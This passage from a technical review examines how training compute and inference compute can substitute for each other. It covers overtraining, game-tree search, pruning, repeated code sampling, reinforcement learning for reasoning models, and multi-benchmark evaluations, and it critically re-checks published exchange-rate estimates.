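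One of Villalobos and Atkinson's illustrations fails under the refit. They wrote that a developer could match Chinchilla with a tenth of its inference compute by using a hundred times as much training compute. That would take a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size, but under the refit, a model smaller than about 15% of Chinchilla's size can't match it, however much text it is trained on.

They also noted that this technique couldn't save training compute at the time, since developers were already training large models close to the Chinchilla optimum. Now that most models are heavily overtrained, developers can move along the curve in either direction. A developer who needs a model for only a few difficult jobs could save training compute by training a larger one on less text.

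### Tree search near perfect play

For Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson fitted playing strength as the sum of two S-shaped curves:

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M).

Here C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes, and each σ is an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steadily, then flattens again. They used only agents that followed one recipe for scaling up, so that changes in network design wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of search. The S-shape is a version of the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a curve made of straight segments joined by rounded corners. That paper reports that the formula also extrapolates Jones's results accurately as inference compute grows.

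Because the two curves add up, training and search can replace each other only while neither has to be near its maximum. Suppose training can contribute up to 1,500 Elo points and search up to 500, and perfect play needs all 2,000. An agent can reach 1,200 points with training alone, with 700 from training and 500 from search, or with any split in between. To reach 1,900, it needs at least 1,400 from training and at least 400 from search. Perfect play requires the maximum from both, so neither can replace any of the other.

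On the fitted surface, weak agents could save 1 order of magnitude of training compute by using slightly over 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute. About 500 points below perfect play, where an agent would win roughly one game in twenty against a perfect opponent, larger networks were no longer enough on their own and agents also needed more search. At that level, adding 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute reduced inference compute by only 1.1 orders.

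The table's "1.6 for 1.6" is therefore misleading. It combines the largest training span with the largest inference span, which come from different curves at opposite ends of the strength range. Jones's rate of 1.2 orders of inference per order of training falls between the rates for weak agents (about 1.6) and strong ones (about 0.7), as expected for a single figure covering the whole range.

### Pruning

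*Pruning* makes a trained network smaller by removing the parameters that matter least. For *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers, removed the 20% of parameters closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle up to 40 times, producing over 4,000 pruned networks of different widths, depths and densities, where density is the share of parameters left. On logarithmic axes, the lines of equal error were nearly straight except for the densest networks, so a wide, heavily pruned network could match the error of a narrow, lightly pruned one, with a predictable trade-off between width and density.

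All that retraining takes compute. If each round removes a share x of the parameters, n rounds multiply training compute by

(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x,

since each round trains a smaller network than the last. Getting down to a density of 10% takes about ten rounds and 4.5 times the original training compute. So a developer gives up about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training to save one order of inference, which is what Villalobos and Atkinson found for the largest networks in the data. Smaller networks got a slightly worse deal, but they suspected that the improvement with size came from overfitting and wouldn't carry over to harder tasks.

 

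This row is hard to rely on for language models. The formula assumes that a network with 90% of its parameters removed takes 90% less compute to train and run. But this method removes individual parameters scattered across the network, and ordinary chips save little work when the zeros are scattered. If every round took as much compute as the first, reaching 10% density would take about eleven times the original training compute, and much of the inference saving would disappear too. Rosenfeld and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pruning shrank networks only two- to fivefold with no increase in error, and the twofold figure came from BERT, a language model.

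### Repeated sampling with cheap and costly verification

The two sampling rows are based on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes five models, from 284 million to 41 billion parameters, that wrote up to a million programs per problem. The researchers scored the models in two ways. For pass@k, they submitted all k programs to the hidden tests, which represents tasks where checking an answer takes few resources. For 10@k, they allowed only ten submissions, which represents tasks where checking takes many. The system first discarded the programs that failed the example tests printed with the problem, over 99% of them, and then chose its ten submissions from the rest.

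On both measures, the share of problems solved rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples, though 10@k bent down slightly at the end. Larger models had steeper lines. Villalobos and Atkinson turned this into a formula in which, over the middle of the range,

accuracy ≈ (a log C_train + A) × (log C_inf − x₀),

where C_inf is now the inference compute per problem, and a, A and x₀ are fitted. Training sets the slope of the line and sampling sets how far along it the model gets. Write X for log C_train + A/a and Y for log C_inf − x₀. Then accuracy is aXY, so each line of equal accuracy is a hyperbola, and saving a little training compute takes Y/X times as much inference compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Higher accuracy moves the hyperbola outwards, where it has a longer efficient stretch, so the span grows.

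Villalobos and Atkinson give inconsistent figures for the size of the exchange. In their text, 2 orders of magnitude of training compute trade for 3 to 4 of inference compute at small scale, and 4 trade for 6 close to perfect accuracy, while their table has 3 for 6. All of these figures need caution. By the 6ND rule, AlphaCode's largest model took about 400 times as much training compute as the smallest, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, so a span of 3 or 4 orders goes beyond the data. Villalobos and Atkinson say they extrapolated over twice the fitted range and have low confidence in the result.

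The formula also assumes part of the conclusion, because it makes every model's accuracy reach 100% with enough samples, however little training the model has had. The Pythia models in Brown and colleagues' later experiments never solved a contest problem, which suggests otherwise. Accepted programs are also not always valid solutions. When the AlphaCode researchers read one accepted program for each of 50 problems, they found that 4% were wrong and another 42% were correct but too slow for the contest's time limits.

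With only ten submissions, accuracy levels off below 100% because the system can't always pick out its correct programs. The span of the trade-off shrinks to 1 order of magnitude of training compute, and the smaller model needs 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the larger one to make up for it. A developer who already has the smaller model needs a bigger increase, about 3 orders of magnitude in Villalobos and Atkinson's illustration, because that model was using less inference compute than the larger one.

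With a million samples and ten submissions, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 30.1% of the problems. The 41-billion-parameter model solved 28.2% with 100,000 samples and 31.8% with a million, so it would reach 30.1% with about 340,000. But each of its samples takes 4.7 times as much compute, so it needs about 60% more inference compute for the same result, as well as 3.7 times the training compute. The larger model is therefore on the wasteful part of the curve, where extra training compute doesn't reduce inference compute. One reason is that DeepMind stopped its training early. Another may be chance, because the set had only 117 problems and the two models' scores at a million samples differ by only two problems.

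### Does repeated sampling level off?

Villalobos and Atkinson tested the same model on results from Minerva, a family of Google models further trained on mathematics. They report that pass@k levelled off after a certain number of samples, as accuracy with limited submissions does. If code behaved the same way with enough samples, the formula for easy verification would be invalid and the smaller span would apply to both cases.

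*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports that majority voting levelled off quickly, reaching 97% of its final accuracy on MATH with 64 samples, while pass@k seemed to keep improving slowly. The data stop at 256 samples, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is too few to show whether pass@k levels off. In Brown and colleagues' longer runs, a small Llama model's pass@k on MATH was still rising well beyond 256 samples. So any levelling off in Minerva's pass@k probably wasn't a hard ceiling, although gains must shrink as pass@k approaches 100%.

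Minerva's results give another reason to distrust coverage at large k. The 62-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% with 256 samples, but some of those problems counted as solved only because one answer happened to match after faulty reasoning. The researchers examined problems of that kind and judged about 30% of them to be false successes. They estimated that coverage would still be above 68% without the false successes. A trade-off curve drawn from the uncorrected figures counts lucky guesses as a benefit of sampling, and this error is largest where the model draws the most samples.

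### Three shapes of curve

Villalobos and Atkinson sorted the curves into three types.

| Shape | Span as performance rises | Examples | Formula that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends flatten | Constant | Overtraining | CES function |
| Both ends flatten | Shrinks | Tree search, sampling with limited submissions | Logarithmic CES function |
| Neither end flattens | Grows | Code with unlimited submissions | Hyperbola |

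Economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function for two inputs that can partly replace each other, such as labour and machines. In the first shape, reaching a given performance takes a minimum amount of both training and inference compute, and no amount of one can make up for too little of the other. In overtraining, the smallest workable model sets the minimum for inference, and the smallest training budget sets the minimum for training. In the second shape, the two minimums move closer to the combination the agent needs as performance nears its maximum, until the curve shrinks to a point. In the third, more of either kind of compute always improves performance.

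The shape may depend less on the technique than on how close the model is to the best possible score. The overtraining span stays constant because no model in the data approaches the minimum possible loss, while the span for Hex disappears because agents can reach perfect play. Code with unlimited submissions was the only convincing example of the third shape, in which the span grows, and Villalobos and Atkinson thought it would probably level off too. Pruning's span also grew, but they attributed that to overfitting. The classification of sampling with limited submissions is doubtful, since their table lists its span as constant with scale and the AlphaCode data cover too small a range to show whether it changes.

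An exchange rate between training and inference compute measured on a hard benchmark may not hold as models improve. There are many ways to replace training with inference when a model solves 30% of a test, but a model that solves 97% may need more of both.

### Combining techniques

Two techniques that each save an order of magnitude of compute would together save two if their savings combined fully. Villalobos and Atkinson could test this only in Hex, where they had data on overtraining and tree search together. The combined span was close to the sum of the separate spans. They considered this a special case, because overtraining changes the size of the network and tree search changes how many times the agent runs it. Overtraining and pruning would probably interfere with each other, since both make the model smaller. Tree search and repeated sampling probably would too, since both run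 the model many times.

From this they estimated that combining techniques could save around 2 to 3 orders of magnitude on most tasks, and more where answers are easy to verify. This estimate is an informed guess based on one pair of techniques in one board game.

The missing row for chain of thought matters more now than it did in 2023. They left it out because they found little data on how its benefits grow with inference compute, and because models at the time either used it or didn't, with no way to adjust the amount. The best evidence they found was for Tree of Thoughts, a search over lines of reasoning, whose accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes. Reasoning models have since made the length of thinking adjustable, and newer estimates of the exchange rate use them.

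### How far a fitted curve can be extended

Even with good data, different surfaces can fit the same points almost equally well but give different predictions outside the range of those points. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions differ. They took four sets of training runs from the literature, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and fitted the usual five-parameter law by the standard method, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other coefficients that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute in each set.

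The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits, depending on the set. Part of this gap arose because the standard method stopped short of the best fit. But better fitting doesn't always remove the gap. In an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

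These results concern loss rather than coverage or Elo, so they don't translate directly into error bars for the table of spans. But an uncertainty of one or two orders of magnitude is as large as most of the spans. It came from a 300-fold extension, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is comparable to the one behind the AlphaCode figures. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend basing forecasts on the whole family of near-equal fits. For a trade-off curve, that would mean tracing the line for each fit, reporting the range of spans, and marking where the measurements end.

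## Re-estimating the trade-off for reasoning models

The 2023 estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute don't cover long reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first *reasoning model*, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and does better when it reasons for longer. Developers also use training compute in a new way for reasoning models, so there is now more than one kind of training compute to trade off against inference compute.

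### A third budget

After pretraining, developers improve a reasoning model with *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program checks them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers scoring above their problem's average more likely and the others less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 mathematics problems at each step, with 16 answers to each.

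Answers usually get longer during training, even though the reward isn't based on length. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a 36-billion-parameter model trained on programming contests. As training went on, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the average answer length. Each point on that line is a later version of the model, so the line combines the effects of more training and longer reasoning.

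Most of the compute for RL goes into inference. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, 64 of the 80 chips only generated answers, and the other 16 updated the model. Longer reasoning therefore increases the compute needed both to train a model and to run it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, once answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, each training step took around four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

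The return on RL also depends on the pretraining before it. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues fitted the success rate after RL with

success rate = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref),

where L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the success rate at the reference amount, and it is higher when the loss is lower. The second says how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, and it grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens D. So more pretraining gives RL a better starting point and also makes it work faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

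RL can make extra samples either more or less useful. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on mathematics with RL and compared them with the originals. Usually, success with one attempt rose but success with 1,024 attempts fell. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, both rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. After training, Qwen's solutions used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24, and this narrowing helps if the strategies it favors suit the problem.

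### Reading the o1 chart

Two graphs in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) started much of the debate about these budgets. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition with one answer per question, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. The points rise in roughly straight lines, but the compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) reads the inference graph as a rise from about 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase in compute. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 30 percentage points.

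| Accuracy | Inference compute | Extra compute for the last 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 100 | 90 |

The second 30 points of accuracy take ten times as much compute as the first, although both gains cover the same distance on the chart. The line also has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

A straight line on a chart with compute on a log scale isn't evidence of a clever method. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that Brown and colleagues' results from plain repeated sampling also look fairly straight between 20% and 80%. Distinguishing a clever method from repeated sampling requires comparing their slopes and ceilings, preferably over the same range of compute.

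OpenAI's other figures allow a rough comparison between longer reasoning and more samples. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000. The thousandfold increase in samples added 19 points, or about 6 per tenfold increase, compared with 30 per tenfold increase in reasoning. Some of that difference arises because 93% is close to the maximum. The odds of a right answer allow for this, and each tenfold increase in samples multiplied them by about 1.7, compared with 4 for each tenfold increase in reasoning. On this test at least, longer reasoning seems to have been a much better use of compute than more samples.

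### How much of the gain needs longer answers

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how many times more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of one developer's ordinary models against their training compute. They found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from. The ratio was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across the models and benchmarks with enough data, it was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

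That is a large gain for a stage that probably added less than 20% to training compute. But Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and couldn't separate reasoning from other improvements made at the same time. About a tenth of the benchmarks in its database also showed essentially no gain.

The reasoning models also wrote far more tokens, so part of the tenfold gain came from extra inference compute. To separate this from the effect of training, Epoch AI compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 can answer with its extended thinking switched off, which seemed to isolate the effect of the training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited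 to training also came from extra inference.

Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used the same two models and corrected for this. He drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5's score fell below that line at Claude 3.5's answer length. This gap is the gain from training when the number of tokens per answer is held fixed. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

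| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain with longer answers | Share that came with longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares come from a single pair of models, and how the two models are related is still a guess. If Claude 3.7 had other improvements, the part due to RL would be smaller than the share in the table. The straight line is also doubtful near the bottom of the scale, where Claude 3.5 scored on Mock AIME. However, Ord found that longer answers still accounted for most of the gain with an S-shaped curve.

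Ord thinks RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. An ordinary model made to write more may gain very little, as in the experiments with adding "Wait", so we can't conclude that 82% of the gain would have been available without RL. The shares show how much of the improvement a provider has to pay for again with every question. They don't show how much each cause contributed alone, because the two depend on each other.

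Together, the two analyses give a rough exchange rate. If reasoning training and answers up to 30 times as long help as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, then about 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute, plus a little RL, replaced one order of magnitude of pretraining compute. That is close to the rates from 2023, but the tenfold estimate is so uncertain that the agreement may be a coincidence.

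### What more reinforcement learning buys

Ord's other argument compares the slopes of the two o1 graphs. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy by about 60 points, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it by about 33 points, from 33% to 66%. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. To match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, a developer would need about 10,000 times more RL compute.

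The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord also uses a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, in which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes a factor of about 7,400. All three figures support the claim that scaling RL compute gives a much smaller return than scaling inference compute by the same factor.

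One reason may be that the model learns little from each answer in RL. An answer of many thousands of tokens may provide only a single "right" or "wrong", whereas every token in pretraining provides a correction. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Comparisons between model generations fit the same pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute on o3 as on o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published its RL compute, so that comparison is weak evidence. Released models also differ in other ways, which Ord notes would make RL look better than it is.

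RL can also replace a complicated inference method. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of o1 wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A hand-designed system chose 50 to submit, and they scored 213 points. An early o3, which had more RL, scored 396 under the same submission limit, using about 1,000 programs per problem and a much simpler selection method. It had learned to check its own work, for example by comparing a fast program with a slow but simple one. The sample counts alone don't show how much inference compute the extra RL saved, since the programs may have taken different amounts of reasoning.

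**Whether more RL is worth the compute depends on how much a developer already uses.** If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only 9%. If RL already matches pretraining, ten times more makes the total 5.5 times as large. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. By July 2025, Grok 4 appeared to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, based on a chart from xAI. Ord therefore expects perhaps one or two more tenfold increases in RL at the leading companies that add little to total compute, after which further gains from RL will require large increases in the total.

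His own rate implies a more exact stopping point. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, then 1% more RL compute is worth 0.5% more inference compute. A developer who wants a given accuracy with the least total compute should add RL until 1% of the RL budget equals 0.5% of lifetime inference compute. At that point, RL uses half as much compute as inference. A heavily used model may be far below that level, so a poor exchange rate doesn't by itself rule out a lot more RL. (This treats a FLOP as equally expensive in both places and assumes that both lines stay straight.)

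### Do better algorithms change the slope?

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of Ord's case, including that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs and that extra inference is often the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve. But it argued that falling prices make the costs less lasting. It also questioned how much anyone can learn from the o1 chart, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and outsiders don't know the details of the training.

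The missing axis numbers are the smaller problem, because Ord's paper reproduces a later OpenAI version of the chart that marks relative compute and confirms that each axis covers about a factor of 100. The small number of points is still a good objection, and so is the narrow evidence, since both training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

Epoch AI also objects that better algorithms can make the RL line steeper. It cites a chart by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older method. If OpenAI could double its RL slope without changing the inference slope, Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

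The paper supports the general point better than it supports the factor of two. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit, so the chart compares a stable recipe with one that broke down. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from ScaleRL, the resulting versions reached nearly the same final accuracy and differed mainly in efficiency. For example, replacing the newer loss function with an older one lowered the exponent that measures efficiency from 2.01 to 1.77. On a weaker baseline, however, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated accuracy ceiling from 52% to 61%. Epoch AI acknowledges that all these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3.

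The same experiments cast doubt on any constant exchange rate for RL. They follow an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is accuracy after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling and C_mid is the compute that gives half the gain. In the standard ScaleRL run, B was 1.92. With that value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only about ten times more compute, and after that more RL does almost nothing. OpenAI's line kept rising over four orders of magnitude. Perhaps its curve is much more gradual, or perhaps OpenAI raised the ceiling along the way by changing the model, the problems or the allowed length.

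Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5% by increasing the answer limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, although reaching half the gain then took over four times as much compute. A larger model had a ceiling of 71% and passed the smaller model's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. The return on RL therefore depends on the other two budgets, and a rate measured with those held fixed won't apply to a developer who increases all three.

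Better training can also raise accuracy without making answers longer. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to judge whether programs were correct before training it to write them. At an average answer length of about 70,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from roughly 33% to 38%. They also made accuracy rise more steeply with answer length by replacing the fixed length limit with a random one, so that the value of a correct answer fell gradually as its length approached the maximum. An algorithmic improvement can therefore also change how much a model gains from inference, and it isn't obvious that Ord's ratio between the two slopes would fall.

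### Comparing many released models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to measure the trade-off between training and inference compute. It was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed international limits on training compute. Such limits would be less useful if developers could get the same abilities by running smaller models for longer.

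Ruiloba Portilla matched benchmark scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted these runs into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands by tokens. He or she then averaged the ten highest scores for each combination and joined the averages into one line for each training-compute band.

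The lines for models with more training compute were generally higher at any given number of tokens. Scores also rose with tokens at first and then levelled off or fell. The same happened when Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the best score came at a larger token count than before. The slopes showed no consistent trend. (Those slopes leave out runs beyond each period's peak, so they measure the rise before the plateau.)

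Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate from the points where the lines crossed 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and models with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The analysis gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders. A gap of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, and the models with less training compute would need 2.8 million tokens. In the long-document test, token counts differed by about one order of magnitude for one order of magnitude of training compute.

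Those figures are in tokens, while the trade-off curves from 2023 are in FLOP. If the model with less training compute is also smaller, each of its tokens takes less compute, so the gap in FLOP is narrower than the gap in tokens. How much narrower depends on the models' sizes, which are unknown for most closed models.

| Size of the better-trained model relative to the other | Gap in inference FLOP | Orders of magnitude |
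|---|---|---|
| Same size | 14 times | 1.16 |
| 1.4 times larger | 10 times | 1.0 |
| 3.2 times larger (the Chinchilla rule) | 4.5 times | 0.66 |
| 10 times larger, same amount of text | 1.4 times | 0.16 |

Modern models are probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom, since developers have used so much of their extra compute to train on more tokens. Reading the cache would further increase the resources needed for the longer answers.

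Training compute is uncertain too. Each band covers a factor of about 3, so two models in bands an order of magnitude apart could differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 30. Because of this uncertainty alone, the rate measured in tokens could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3. Ruiloba Portilla also warns that the training figures for most closed models are estimates with wide margins of error.

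### What the averages can hide

A line through the best ten scores in each band may include different models at its left and right ends, so it doesn't show how any one model's score changes with longer reasoning. If newer models are both better and more verbose, the line rises even if no individual model gains from extra tokens. Similarly, a plateau could appear because the runs with the most tokens come from weaker, verbose models, while the best models could still have improved with more tokens.

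The GPQA Diamond figures may be an example. The benchmark has 198 questions, so if the token counts cover one pass through it, the models with more training compute used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,000. About 560 tokens is typical of an ordinary model's answer, and about 8,000 is typical of a reasoning model's. The figures may therefore compare large ordinary models with smaller reasoning models. If so, the trade-off includes the effect of reasoning training as well as the extra tokens.

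Averaging the top ten also favours bands with more runs. Suppose scores in two bands have the same average and a standard deviation of 10 points, but one band has 100 runs and the other has 20. The top-ten average would be nearly 10 points higher in the larger band, even though its models were no better. Several settings of one good model could also fill many of the ten places. A fairer test would use the same models across the whole line and vary only how long they reason.

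### The two gpt-oss models

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open OpenAI models comes closer to that test. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and users can set the reasoning effort of each. Training the larger model took about nine times as much compute, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so most of the extra compute must have gone into training on more tokens.

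Running the two models at low and high effort gives four scores on each benchmark. Let α be the points gained from ten times more training compute and β the points gained from ten times more output tokens. Then α/β is how many orders of magnitude more output tokens would replace one order of magnitude more training compute. For example, if α is 10 and β is 20, then α/β is 0.5.

The larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one did. On tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to help simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on harder benchmarks. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model could solve the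 easier tasks with extra reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes from this that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the slopes indicate the opposite. If the larger model starts ahead and also gains more from each extra token, giving both models more tokens widens the gap, and the smaller model has to reason much longer to catch up, if it can at all. On tau2-bench the gap narrows, so inference replaces training more effectively there.

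Each slope is calculated from only two points, so it can't show a plateau or any other bend, and a small random error in one score could change it a lot. The ratio of two slopes is even less reliable when the smaller one is close to zero. The figure of 5.15 is therefore better evidence that the rate differs between tasks than of what the rate is on SciCode.

Ruiloba Portilla also infers that models with more training compute use tokens more efficiently. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found no such advantage for larger models in one family. They gave five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. The larger models could handle much longer lists, but when they got a problem right, they used about as many tokens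 as the smaller ones.

Both findings can be true. A larger model that solves more problems than a smaller one at the same length will reach a given benchmark score with fewer tokens, even if it uses just as many on the problems both can solve. The smaller model may score lower because some problems are too hard for it, and a larger token budget would help only if it could solve them by thinking for longer. All five models had also learned to imitate the same teacher's reasoning, which may have made their answers similar in length.

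## Testing whether a curve holds for other kinds of task

Most of the trade-off curves so far come from games, mathematics and code, where the answer follows from the question and a program can usually check it. Much of the work people give to language models is different. The trade-off between training and inference compute already seems to depend on the task. When Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, the one that gained more from extra tokens varied by benchmark. A developer needs to know what determined a curve's slope before applying it to a new field.

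### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

Published curves are hard to compare across tasks because the models, tools and rules differ from one study to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps these as similar as possible. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The study covers 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers ran six of them on all five main benchmarks. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier results, from ten models on one and five on the other.

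| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Give medical answers, scored against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
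| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Find hidden "flags" by breaking into systems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

On the main benchmarks, each model ran every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Either way, it could submit again, up to 999 times. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier part. A separate model ended a run that had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

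The token limits count input as well as output, and an agent rereads its history at every turn. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues equate 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn, most of which must be rereading. A limit of ten million tokens therefore allows far less than ten million tokens of reasoning, and these curves can't be plotted on the same axis as curves that count only output.

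### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers compared scores at their own budget limits with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
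| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

(The usual limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench count only output tokens, so the real increases there were smaller than they look.)

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench's slope is close to FrontierMath's. Its gain looks small because its budget grew by only 37%. The researchers' analysis of plateaus supports this. They called a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget implied a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last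 Exam, five of six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens when they had no feedback. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

A curve can also be flat because the model starts repeating itself before it runs out of tokens. Without feedback, repetition ended every HealthBench run and 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, so these results can't show what 10 or 30 million tokens of varied work would achieve. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up their budget, and one would expect a larger budget to help those runs.

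The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is between one and two problems. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

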